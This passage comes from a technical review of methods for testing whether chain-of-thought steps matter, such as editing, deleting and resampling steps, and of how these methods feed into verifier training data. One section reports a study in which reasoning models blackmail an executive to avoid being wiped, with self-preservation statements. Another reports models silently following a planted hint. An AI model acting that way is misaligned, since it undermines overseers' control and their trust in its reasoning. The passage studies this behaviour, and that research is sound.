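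Damage to the surrounding text is probably a greater danger to the test. Yee and colleagues replaced ten characters at random in the text before the error, without touching any numbers. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate rose from 69.5% to 98.6%, and almost all of these recoveries were unfaithful. An editing program that accidentally introduced a few typos would make nearly every step look unused. Paraphrasing, by contrast, made von Recum and colleagues' models express doubt about half as often as usual and give more wrong answers. An edit should therefore change the number and leave every other character as it was.

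A labeler can test a step it suspects is wrong by correcting it, which leaves no error for the model to repair. For example, it can change "12 × 7 = 82" to "12 × 7 = 84" and see whether the answer changes from 97 to 99. But the labeler must know the right value, and if a step is already correct, any change to its value makes it wrong.

To detect false confirmation, the labeler edits a step to learn what the model would have written if that step had been wrong. The planted value should therefore resemble a mistake the model might really make, and adding 10 to a product may not produce one. The labeler can get a more realistic value by having the model write the step many times and planting one of the wrong values it gives.

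## What does removing or resampling an earlier step show?

Many steps contain no value to edit. "First work out how many pens came in each kind of box" is a plan, and a step establishing that *n* is even has no number to replace. For such steps, researchers remove text or have the model generate it again. They do this in four ways, which test different things. As an example, the correct solution to the pens problem has four steps: step 1 is 12 × 7 = 84, step 2 is 5 × 9 = 45, step 3 is 84 + 45 = 129 and step 4 is 129 − 30 = 99.

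| Operation | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truncating the chain | Keep steps 1 and 2 and ask for the answer at once | How far has the text up to this point settled the answer? |
| Deleting one step | Remove step 1, keep steps 2 and 3, and ask for the answer | Can the model do without this step if it has the others? |
| Deleting a set of steps | Remove steps 1 and 3 together and ask for the answer | Which steps are enough between them? |
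| Resampling a step | Go back to the start of step 1 and have the model write everything from there many times | Would the answer have been different if the model had written something else here? |

In the first three operations, the researcher adds a phrase such as "So the answer is" and has the model complete it. The researcher also has to remove step 4, or the model could copy the 99. The phrase should continue the chain itself because, as Jia and Mu point out, asking in a new turn lets the model solve the problem again from the question, which makes the chain look less important than it was.

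### Necessity and sufficiency

A set of steps is sufficient if the model reaches the right answer from the question and those steps alone. A step is necessary if the model fails without it. The pens problem takes four operations. Suppose a model can do at most two without writing anything down.

| Steps the model sees | Operations left to do | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | No |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | Yes |
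| 2 and 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 only | 3 | No |

This model fails without its chain of thought but succeeds when we delete any single step. It fails only when we delete step 3 along with step 1 or step 2. Someone who deleted the steps one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model didn't need the chain.

Redundancy of this kind is the main cause of false negatives in deletion tests. The deleted result may appear elsewhere in the text, as 84 does in step 3, or the model may work it out again from the question. In both cases the model can still reach the same answer, even if it took the 84 from step 1 when it originally wrote step 3.

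### Deleting one sentence and deleting many

Long chains of thought contain many such duplicates. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied five open reasoning models on two sets of difficult math problems. They deleted a single sentence, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced the model's activations for it with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, the change did not affect whether the model could reach the right answer. They attributed this to redundancy and then deleted sets of sentences.

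They sampled five answers from each shortened chain and called it sufficient if at least four were right. But a "chain" consisting only of the sentence "The answer is 99" would pass that test, so they added a second score, attainability. It compares how surprising different texts are to the model, as measured by their perplexity (PPL). With the question in view, the model assigns one perplexity to the full chain, one to the shortened chain, and one to the bare correct answer with no reasoning before it. The score is

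$$\text{attainability} = \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{bare}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{short}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{bare}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{full}}}$$

The score is 1 if the shortened chain is exactly as surprising as the full chain, and 0 if it is as surprising as the bare answer. Chains had to score at least 0.8.

Nikankin and colleagues first removed sentences that gave the answer away and cut the chain at the earliest point from which the model could answer. They then kept deleting sentences as long as the remainder passed both tests. When they used the model's internal gradients to choose the order of deletion, 18% to 31% of the shortened chain remained, depending on the model and the problems. A random order did almost as well, leaving 22% to 33%.

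The model may still have used the other 70% or 80%. In the pens example, step 3 alone is sufficient, and so are steps 1 and 2 together. The order of deletion determines which of these remains, so a step can be "removable" just because the procedure reached it first. Cutting the chain early also discards most of the checks that a model writes after finding its answer, so the percentages don't measure whether those checks tested anything.

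Nikankin and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro which sentences were removable. Given the whole chain, it was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they had told it to keep any sentence that a later one needed for logical support. Under that instruction, Gemini would keep step 1, since step 3 uses the 84, while the deletion test could well label step 1 removable. Some of Gemini's apparent mistakes may therefore correctly describe which steps used which.

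Basu and Chakraborty (2026) report a more extreme result in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. They deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. On GSM8K, Kimi-K2.5 got 96% of the problems right with a chain of thought and 2% without one, but deleting a single sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. They call this "scaffolding", meaning that the model needs to write steps but the particular steps hardly matter. Redundancy among the steps would produce the same pattern.

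Their figures call for some caution. Kimi-K2.5 reached its original answer from any one sentence of the chain about 91% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with 2% accuracy from no sentences. The equivalent figure for o4-mini was 1.7%, although a strong model should solve most grade-school problems from the question alone. Problems with eliciting or reading the models' answers seem a likelier explanation than such large differences in how the models reason.

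### What would the model have written instead?

After a deletion, the later steps that remain are ones the model wrote with the deleted step in view. Resampling discards them. In *Thought Anchors*, the researchers kept everything before a sentence $S_i$ and had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model write the rest 100 times. Each of these rollouts begins with some replacement sentence $T_i$ and ends in an answer. They compared these answers, $A'_{S_i}$, with the answers $A_{S_i}$ from 100 rollouts that kept $S_i$:

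$$\text{resampling importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the replacement means the same as the original, the comparison reveals little, so a second measure uses only the rollouts in which it means something different:

$$\text{counterfactual importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

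Suppose that every rollout ends at either 99 or 97, and that 90% of the rollouts that keep a sentence end at 99, compared with 40% of those that replace it with a different one. The importance of the sentence is then 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. It would be zero if the two sets of answers had the same distribution. The measure is never negative, so a sentence that leads the model into an error can score as high as one that corrects an error.

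The study used ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one right and one wrong solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked had the highest counterfactual importance, and calculations and recalled facts had less. The researchers also tried truncation, in which they made the model answer just before and just after each sentence. Calculations mattered most by that measure.

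One of the problems shows why the two measures disagree. It asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, which overlooks a leading zero. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal, which leads to the correct answer, 19. Resampling shows a sharp rise in accuracy at sentence 13. Truncation doesn't show this rise, because a model that has only just decided to convert the number can't yet give the result. The calculations that follow score highly under truncation because they let the model work out the answer, but the model will usually carry them out once it has chosen the conversion.

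The low scores of calculations don't show that later steps ignored them. The study converts sentences to vectors and counts two sentences as different in meaning only if their cosine similarity is below 0.8. "12 × 7 = 84" and "12 × 7 = 82" would probably count as the same sentence, so the measure would leave out the one comparison that matters for labeling step 1. Calculations also rarely change when the model rewrites them, and according to the study, its estimates are unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ.

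A labeler could instead group the resampled steps by the value they produce. If 90 of 100 attempts at step 1 give 84 and 10 give 82, it can compare how often the continuations from each group reach 99. The ratio of those two success rates is the likelihood ratio for a right answer, and the wrong values are ones the model actually produces. However, a model that almost never makes the mistake will provide few examples of it.

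### Content that comes back

After a sentence is replaced once, its content can still appear later in the chain. The model might begin with the boxes of 9 pens instead and calculate 12 × 7 two lines later. The answer would then stay the same, and the calculation would look unimportant.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how persistent a sentence is in this sense. They resample from the sentence, search the new continuation for the closest match in meaning, and resample again from there if the match is close enough. The number of rounds that the content survives is its resilience. They then calculate importance using only the rollouts in which the content never returns:

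$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

They applied this to a test scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is about to have it wiped and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them completely hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Plans were harder to remove and had more influence. All kinds of sentences had scored roughly the same on the ordinary counterfactual measure of importance.

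The result for plans is weakened because the measure selects rollouts by what the model wrote later. A chain that never returns to the idea of threatening the executive will rarely end in a threat, whatever caused it to take another course. Similarly, in the arithmetic example, rollouts that never mention 84 mostly took another route or went wrong, so a low success rate among them would partly reflect the selection. The finding about self-preservation doesn't have this weakness, since the outcome stayed the same despite the selection.

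An influence can also be too spread out for any single-sentence test to find. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They picked 40 chains in which the model gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then added longer and longer openings of each chain to a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the whole chain, with no single sentence responsible for the shift.

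### Edits from outside the model

Macar and colleagues also tested whether inserted text has the same effect as text the model might have written itself. They inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. These sentences were handwritten or came from other models or the same model's other chains. For comparison, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. The inserted sentences had small and inconsistent effects, mostly close to zero, while the resampled sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely.

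A language model's continuation depends only on the text before it, not on who wrote that text, so the resampled sentences must have worked better because of their wording. They were also often more specific. For example, "However, that's speculative" responds to a particular idea in the previous sentence, while "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere. Value edits also insert text from outside, which isn't a problem in itself, but the effect of wording is another reason to plant a wrong value that the model itself sometimes produces.

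The advantage of resampling was also less clear in mathematics. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences had no immediate effect on the following text, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones. On MATH problems, the figures were 9.2% for handwritten sentences and 32.3% for resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

### Pruning by estimated necessity

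*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines resampling with deletion. It uses definitions from the work of computer scientist Judea Pearl on causation. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that supplying the chain would turn a wrong answer into a right one. The probability of necessity is the chance that a right answer would become wrong if a given step were different.

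In practice, they start from a chain that reaches the right answer and treat it as sufficient. For each step in turn, a model writes a replacement that differs in meaning and continues from it $k$ times. Another model, $V$, scores each resulting chain $\bar{S}^{(j)}$. The step's estimated necessity is

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V\big(\bar{S}^{(j)}\big)$$

The procedure keeps steps that score above a threshold and drops the others. The table shows the results for chains from DeepSeek-R1, with replacements from DeepSeek-V3.

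| Questions | Tokens before / after | Steps before / after | Accuracy before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 451.6 / 135.1 | 6.7 / 3.2 | 99.0% / 99.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 368.2 / 167.9 | 7.6 / 3.1 | 87.1% / 94.9% |
| MATH-500 | 828.8 / 214.5 | 29.7 / 6.1 | 93.2% / 97.6% |
| AIME | 3,052.5 / 1,639.3 | 157.8 / 68.3 | 79.2% / 92.6% |

The gains in accuracy don't show that a model reasons better when it writes less, because the pruning procedure has access to the correct answer. Yu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are a fairer test, with mixed results. They trained three small models on 1,229 chains, either pruned or unpruned. On MATH-500, one model scored 78.2% with the pruned chains and 81.6% with the unpruned ones, though it wrote about 37% fewer tokens after training on the pruned ones. The other two scored 9 and 27 points higher with the pruned chains.

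The necessity score is closely related to Monte Carlo labeling. If $V$ checked only the final answer, the average in the formula would be the soft label of the replacement step, and necessity would be 1 minus that label. A necessity of 0.2 would then mean the model still reaches the right answer 80% of the time from the replacement. If the replacement is wrong and the original step always leads to the right answer, a successful rollout is only 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as likely from the original as from the replacement. At a necessity of 0.9, it is 10 times as likely. A labeler could use these scores to find steps whose Monte Carlo labels give little evidence of whether the step is correct.

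This works only if the replacement is wrong. Yu and colleagues' formal definition requires an incorrect step, but their procedure only requires the new step to have a different meaning. In the pens problem, the replacement could be a correct calculation of the boxes of 9. A low score would then show that the problem can be solved correctly in more than one way, not that the model repairs mistakes. Their $V$ also depends on whether the chain is coherent, so the published scores can't be converted directly into likelihood ratios.

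### Problems the model can solve without the chain

If a model can answer a question directly, truncating its chain of thought hardly changes the answer, as Lanham and colleagues found on easy science questions. The answer will therefore seem independent of the steps the model wrote.

Jia and Mu's experiments separate the effect of problem difficulty from the effect of error type. When they altered numbers or operators in Gemma-2-9B-IT's solutions, the share of continuations that followed the error rose from 3.9% on GSM8K to 64.5% on multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. That raises the likelihood ratio of a right answer from about 1.04 to 2.8. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share rose from about 12% to 78% between the same two tasks. Changing the size of the numerical error changed the share by at most 4 percentage points. Even across 29 exam subjects with the same four-option format,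 the share ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

The 40.9% error rate reported for BIG-Bench Hard as a whole is probably too high. Two annotators found that the automatic labels for these tasks had marked many right answers wrong because they were written as a word or an option letter. In a random sample, the annotators found an error rate of 24%, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. At 24%, the ratio for a right answer would be about 1.3, not 1.7. The multistep arithmetic problems are probably unaffected because their answers are whole numbers.

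Difficulty here depends on the model, so a better model can solve some problems without its chain that a weaker model can't. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed between 2.7% and 16.8% of the errors across three datasets, even though it was less accurate than Gemma on all of them. Jia and Mu think its training made it more likely to check itself, so low dependence on the chain doesn't always mean the problem is easy.

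Most of the studies above deal with this by selecting which problems to use. Nikankin and colleagues kept a problem only if the model failed it at least four out of five times without its chain, which excluded between 17% and 28% of the MATH-500 problems on which it had finished reasoning. *Thought Anchors* used problems the model sometimes failed even with a chain. A labeler has to label easy problems too. It can first ask the model for the answer without the chain, and if the model gets it right, an unchanged answer after a deletion is no evidence that the later steps ignored the deleted one.

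### Influence on the answer and dependence between steps

Most of these measures show how much a step influences the final answer, but a labeler needs to know whether a particular later step used or tested a particular earlier one. If the model independently recalculates 12 × 7 and compares the result with step 1, it tests that step, but deleting either calculation would leave the answer at 99. Conversely, a planning sentence may change the answer by leading the model to use a different method, even if no later step uses a result from that sentence.

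Resampling also describes an average over many continuations, while a labeler may have to judge just one. If the model carries 84 forward in half of its continuations and recalculates it in the rest, resampling can reveal that proportion, but not which of the two happened in the rollout being labeled.

*Thought Anchors* does include a measure for pairs of sentences. It is the probability that a later sentence $F$, or something close to it in meaning, appears when the model keeps $S_i$, minus the probability that it appears after a different replacement:

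$$\text{importance}(S_i \to F) = P(F \mid S_i \text{ kept}) - P(F \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$$

One problem is to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. In a wrong solution, the model counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49 and got a difference of 89 instead of 90. The sentence stating the 89 raised the probability of the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 0.24, and the remark raised the probability of going through the steps again by 0.32, so the rechecking depended on the result. Later the model rechecked the hundreds place, which it had counted correctly, and this raised the probability of a sentence beginning "Correct" by 0.43. That check could not have found the mistake in the units place, even though the links between these sentences are strong.

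The measure can also miss a later step's dependence on a number. If a resampled step 1 gave 82 and the model then wrote 82 + 45 = 127, that line would probably count as a match for the original 84 + 45 = 129. The score would then be close to zero, even though the later step had used the new value.

A second method in *Thought Anchors* prevents the model from attending to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions change for the words of each later sentence. This avoids the need to match sentences. In the base-16 example, it linked the sentence that calculates the decimal value to two later ones, in which the model decides to verify the value and then confirms it. Across the 20 chains, however, these scores had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The method also requires access to the model's internals,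 and if the model has restated a value, blocking the original sentence leaves the restatement visible.

In Levy and colleagues' deletion study, the model rewrote only a chosen target sentence, which is closer to what a labeler needs. To test a link between numbers, the labeler could keep the rollout up to the target step, replace the earlier result everywhere it appears, and have the model rewrite only the target step. If every earlier 84 becomes 94 and the model writes 94 + 45 = 139, it is using the stated value. Changing every copy prevents the model from taking the original 84 from elsewhere in the chain, but it can still recalculate 12 × 7 from the question.

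## Which checks have improved oversight data, and by how much?

A developer who trains verifiers needs more accurate labels and a verifier that finds more errors after training on them. Most of the experiments described so far measured neither label accuracy nor how many errors the trained verifier found. The few studies that measured at least one of these either filtered existing labels or built solutions with known dependencies between steps.

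### Keeping the labels that two methods agree on

The best-known filter, the consensus filtering of Zhang and colleagues, keeps only the solutions where the judge and the Monte Carlo rollouts agree on the first error, but it doesn't test dependence. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A verifier trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels (46.5), and clearly better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels (40.1). The three verifiers hardly differed at picking the best of eight solutions.

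As an invented example of what such a filter removes, suppose that eight rollouts accept a wrong step 94% of the time, that the judge misses 40% of wrong steps, and that the two fail independently. Out of 100 wrong steps, both methods would accept about 38 and both would reject about 4. The filter discards the other 58, on which the methods disagree. Some 56 of these are errors that the judge caught and the rollouts repaired, and they would have been useful negative examples. About 38 of the 42 wrong steps that remain are still labelled correct, compared with 94 of 100 under rollouts alone. If the judge accepts 95% of right steps and the rollouts accept practically all of them, the likelihood ratio of a positive label rises from 1.06 to about 2.5.

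Zhang and colleagues applied the filter to 3 million solutions, which left 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels had given similar results before filtering, but hard labels did much better afterwards. The resulting 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the much larger judge that had helped to label its data. It also found about 290 of the 521 errors in solutions with right answers, while the verifier trained on human labels found 174. That gain can't be credited to the filter alone, because the new verifier also had more than five times as much training data as the human-labeled one. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a method that does better on the MATH problems, but the consensus-filtered model is still the strongest overall in that paper's comparison.

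### Discounting rollouts that revise the step

The relabeling by Xie and colleagues, which counts a rollout against a step if the rollout openly repairs that step, comes closer to a dependence check. Before computing the Monte Carlo label, they show a language model the problem, the earlier steps, the step in question and one successful rollout. They then compute the hard label from the revised outcomes, so a step loses its positive label only if all of its successful rollouts are changed to failures.

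They compared the labels with human ones from PRM800K. The table shows four of the seven completers, with a 7-billion-parameter judge:

| Completer | F1 before / after | Accuracy before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.698 / 0.731 | 65.5% / 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.671 / 0.729 | 66.5% / 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.521 / 0.685 | 61.0% / 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.549 / 0.680 | 63.1% / 66.7% |

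F1 rose for every completer, with the largest gains for the general-purpose models in the last two rows. The judge with 14 billion parameters was not consistently better than the smaller one. The best combination of completer and judge reached a labeling accuracy of only 71.0%.

The two scores also show how often the filter changed a label wrongly. Let TP be the share of all steps that belong to the class F1 is measuring and have the right label. Then

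$$\text{TP} = \frac{F_1\,(1-\text{accuracy})}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this share rose from 21% to 35%. Discounting a rollout can only turn a positive label into a negative one, so F1 presumably measures how well the labels identify wrong steps. If so, the share of steps that were right and labeled right fell from 40% to 34%. About two-thirds of the labels the filter changed were therefore changed correctly, and the other third were right steps now marked as wrong. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the completer used to make the training data, 62% of the changes were correct. Xie and colleagues call the method a "high-precision filter", which seems too generous.

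Other judges make similar mistakes. In the *C2-Faith* tests, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrongly flagged 10% to 11% of correct steps, and DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged almost 30%.

The gains carried over to verifiers. Xie and colleagues labeled 128,000 solutions, containing about a million steps, and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three versions of the labels:

| Labels | GSM8K: errors found / correct passed | Omni-MATH: errors found / correct passed | Average ProcessBench F1 |
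|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 33.2% / 92.7% | 12.9% / 54.6% | 30.4 |
| After discounting open repairs | 55.6% / 94.5% | 20.8% / 55.7% | 44.3 |
| After iterative relabeling as well | 65.5% / 95.1% | 32.9% / 61.9% | 57.4 |

The filter improved the verifier mainly by helping it find more errors. It did little to help the verifier accept correct solutions, and on Omni-MATH the verifier still rejected almost half of them. This is expected because the filter can't restore credit to a correct step whose rollouts all failed.

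Iterative relabeling involves no dependence check. The verifier scores its own training data, and its score replaces any label that differs from it by more than a threshold. Xie and colleagues retrained the verifier this way three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of their main gain of 27 points, 13.9 came from the filter and 13.1 from the iterations. The split was also about even for a smaller verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, which rose from 26.0 to 32.4 with the filter and then to 39.0 with the iterations.

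The filter may account for somewhat more than half of the gain, because the published F1 scores don't quite match the published shares of errors found and correct solutions passed. If we recalculate F1 from those shares, the larger verifier's averages become 31.1, 47.0 and 57.7, and the filter accounts for 60% of the gain.

When the verifier picked the best of eight solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 71.5% with Monte Carlo labels to 74.7% with filtered labels, and to 75.9% after the iterations. Choosing the most common answer instead gave 75.8%.

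### Was it the dependence check that helped?

The judge is prompted to decide whether the step "is actually correct", considering the problem and the earlier steps as well as any later corrections. This is broader than the method's description, in which the judge only checks whether the rollout corrects the step. A judge that spots the error in 12 × 7 = 82 can therefore reject the step even if the rollout repairs it silently. That is good for the labels, but some of the 13.9 points may come from ordinary judging.

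In one published example, a solution that needs the prime factors of 10,101 treats 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. The verifier trained on Monte Carlo labels gave this step a score of 88.9 out of 100, and the one trained on filtered labels gave it 42.6. The second verifier may have learned from rollouts that went back and factored such numbers, or from a judge that could factor them unaided.

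Xie and colleagues did not run two controls that would separate the explanations. The first would give the judge the step without the rollout. The second would include the rollout but ask only whether a later passage corrects the step.

The distinction matters because a filter that looks only for open repairs would miss many false confirmations. Take the earlier case in which a rollout recovers from a wrong step 30% of the time and the labeler uses eight rollouts. The following rates are made up for illustration:

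| What the filter catches | Chance that a rollout still gives false credit | Wrong steps labeled correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 94% |
| 80% of all recoveries | 6% | 39% |
| 80% of open repairs, when half of recoveries are silent | 18% | 80% |
| All open repairs, when half of recoveries are silent | 15% | 73% |

Even a perfect detector of open repairs would leave almost three-quarters of the wrong steps with a positive label, because one silent repair among the eight rollouts is enough to make the label positive. Soft labels would improve more: the average for a wrong step would fall from 0.30 to 0.15, because each rollout the detector finds lowers it.

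The benefit also depends on the completer, since some models, like Claude 3 Opus in Yee and colleagues' experiment, hardly ever repair errors openly.

False alarms do the most harm on hard problems. If rollouts from a correct step succeed 90% of the time, the labeler will almost always label the step correctly even after losing a quarter of the successes. If they succeed only 20% of the time, the same loss raises the share of correct steps marked wrong from 17% to 27%. The harm is greater if the judge misinterprets the step itself, because it may then reject every rollout for the same reason.

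### Building solutions with a known error

Instead of working out afterwards whether a continuation used a wrong step, one can write a continuation that is certain to use it. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, do this for logic problems:

1. A program builds a correct chain of inferences from rule templates, and a symbolic prover confirms each step.
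2. The program picks a step and plants an error that suits its rule. For example, if exactly one of two statements is true and the first is true, the error might be to conclude that the second is true as well.
3. The prover checks that the false conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. If it does follow, the program discards the example.
4. The program treats the false conclusion as a fact and recomputes every later step from it.
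5. The correct and the flawed chain are put into ordinary language, with the same names and background story.

In the pens example, this would produce the continuation that carries 82 forward and ends at 97. No line could repair the error, and we would know for certain where the first error was.

Chi and Wang trained verifiers on 20,000 such examples and used them to select among eight solutions on seven logical reasoning benchmarks. Average accuracy was 0.591 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.615 for Qwen-2.5-7B, up from 0.528 and 0.567 with the untrained models as selectors. The advantage over the best existing verifiers was smaller, as these scored 0.575 for Llama and 0.610 for Qwen.

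It is also unclear whether the Llama verifier beats a simple majority vote. The published average for majority voting is 0.574, but the seven scores behind it average 0.609, above the verifier's 0.591. At least one of those scores must be wrong, because on one benchmark the majority vote beats a selector that always picks a right answer when there is one. For Qwen, the figures are consistent, and the verifier beats the majority vote by 0.615 to 0.540.

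The training carried over to mathematics to some extent, although none of the examples involved it. Llama's average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 without training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. But 4.1 is close to no ability, and 19.2 is still low. Zhang and colleagues also tested two Llama-based verifiers that other developers had trained on Monte Carlo labels for math problems, and these scored 26.6 and 28.4. Those verifiers were trained on more than ten times as much data, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of label is better.

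The main limitation is that the program can only plant errors that its templates provide for. Three types of confusion about "and", "or" and "exactly one of" make up 54% of the training set. Real solutions also fail because the model misreads the question, forgets a case or applies a theorem where it doesn't hold. Proving that a planted error doesn't follow from the earlier steps requires a problem that a prover can handle, which rules out most reasoning in ordinary language.

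In 5.9% of the examples, the "error" is a valid inference that the chain has already made. Including this error type could do harm, because a verifier that learns to reject these repeats may also learn to reject rechecks, which often repeat an earlier calculation on purpose.

Recomputing the later steps doesn't always change the answer. In one example, the correct chain infers that a baker makes animal-shaped pastries, and from this that baking brings him joy. The flawed chain omits the first inference, which leaves the second unsupported, but all the later conclusions are the same and the final answer is right. Monte Carlo labeling would probably credit the unsupported step.

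Chi and Wang didn't test how much the recomputation contributes. A suitable control would have the same planted errors but unchanged later steps. A process reward model scores the wrong step without access to the later ones, so recomputing them may not help it much there. Recomputation could matter more for scoring the later steps, all of which Chi and Wang label as wrong. Without it, a verifier could learn to identify these steps by their inconsistency with the planted error.

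Labeling everything after an error as wrong works only because these chains never recover. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes rules for solutions that might. A step is labeled wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. Under these rules, 82 + 45 = 127 is wrong because it uses the erroneous 82, but 84 + 45 = 129 is right because it silently repairs the error. To apply the rules, a labeler has to know whether the later step used the earlier one, which a dependence check could show.

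### Steps that come too soon

A correct solution can also provide negative examples. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) create them by presenting a later step as the next step at an earlier point. After "12 × 7 = 84", for example, the line "129 − 30 = 99" is true but comes too soon, because nothing has established the 129. They train the verifier to score the actual next step higher than the premature one. This expanded a set of about 26,000 pairs of right and wrong steps to about 220,000 without new human labels.

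The new training started from Zhang and colleagues' consensus-filtered verifier. On PRMBench, a benchmark of errors in individual steps, it cut the share of wrong steps the verifier accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of right steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. Right steps had been about 1.4 times as likely as wrong ones to be accepted, and were about 1.9 times as likely after the training.

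The premature steps helped only when combined with the new training objective. Adding them under the usual objective, which scores each step separately, left the rate of accepted wrong steps at 67.0%. Comparing right and wrong steps directly, without the premature ones, lowered it to 61.1%. The full method, which also ordered the pairs from easy to hard, lowered it further, to 47.1%.

Some of these negatives are probably mislabeled. In the pens problem, a solver can calculate 5 × 9 = 45 before 12 × 7 = 84, since neither calculation depends on the other. Treating 5 × 9 = 45 as a wrong first step would teach the verifier to prefer one arbitrary order. Agrawal and colleagues drop pairs in which the verifier currently scores the negative step higher, which may remove some of these cases. A more direct fix would be to extract the later step's premises and use the step as a negative only if a premise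 is still missing.

Agrawal and colleagues also explain why accepting wrong solutions is so harmful when a verifier picks the best of many. Suppose that a share *p* of the candidates is right, and that the verifier accepts every right candidate and a share α of the wrong ones. However many candidates there are, the chance of picking a right one can't exceed

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha}$$

With *p* at 50% and α at 20%, the limit is 83%. They argue that rejecting right candidates only slows the search, but their proof assumes that the verifier never accepts a wrong one. If it makes both kinds of mistake and rejects a share β of the right candidates, the odds of picking a right one approach the prior odds multiplied by (1 − β)/α, the likelihood ratio of a pass. Both kinds of mistake therefore lower the limit.

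### Making each step declare its premises

A model can also be required to state what each step depends on as it writes. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early format for this, Natural Program. The model numbers the facts in the question, then begins each step with the numbers of the statements that step relies on. A language model then checks each step and is given only that step and the statements it cites.

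In the pens example, the sum might be written "#6 (by #4, #5): 84 + 45 = 129", where #4 is the first multiplication. If the result in #4 is 82, a checker who sees only #4 and #5 has no source for the 84. The format can therefore expose a silent repair that is easy to overlook in a long solution.

Ling and colleagues tested step-by-step checking with GPT-3.5-turbo on six sets of problems, each with 50 valid and 50 flawed chains. When the model checked a whole chain at once, it accepted 97% of the valid chains but rejected only 7% of the flawed ones. When it checked each step against only the premises cited for that step, it accepted 85% and rejected 54%. Average accuracy rose from 52% to 69%, and the likelihood ratio of a pass rose from about 1.04 to 1.85. Accuracy fell to 57% when the model saw all the earlier text instead of only the cited premises, and to 53% when the prompt had no worked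 example.

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) adds the premises after the reasoning is written. A language model translates each step into formal logic, and a solver checks whether the step follows from what is already established. If it doesn't, the language model looks for a supporting premise in the question, a source document or common sense. A step fails if it contradicts what came before, if the model finds no suitable premise, or if the model can't translate it.

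The table shows how the system performed on chains by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a pass in favor of a right final answer, calculated from the two columns before it:

| Questions | Chains that passed | Right answers, all chains | Right answers, chains that passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic) | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 5.1 |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 1.7 |
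| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 1.2 |

For logic puzzles, which translate easily into formal logic, passing the check was good evidence that the final answer was correct, but for biomedical questions it was weak evidence. These results don't show how many of the approved steps were right.

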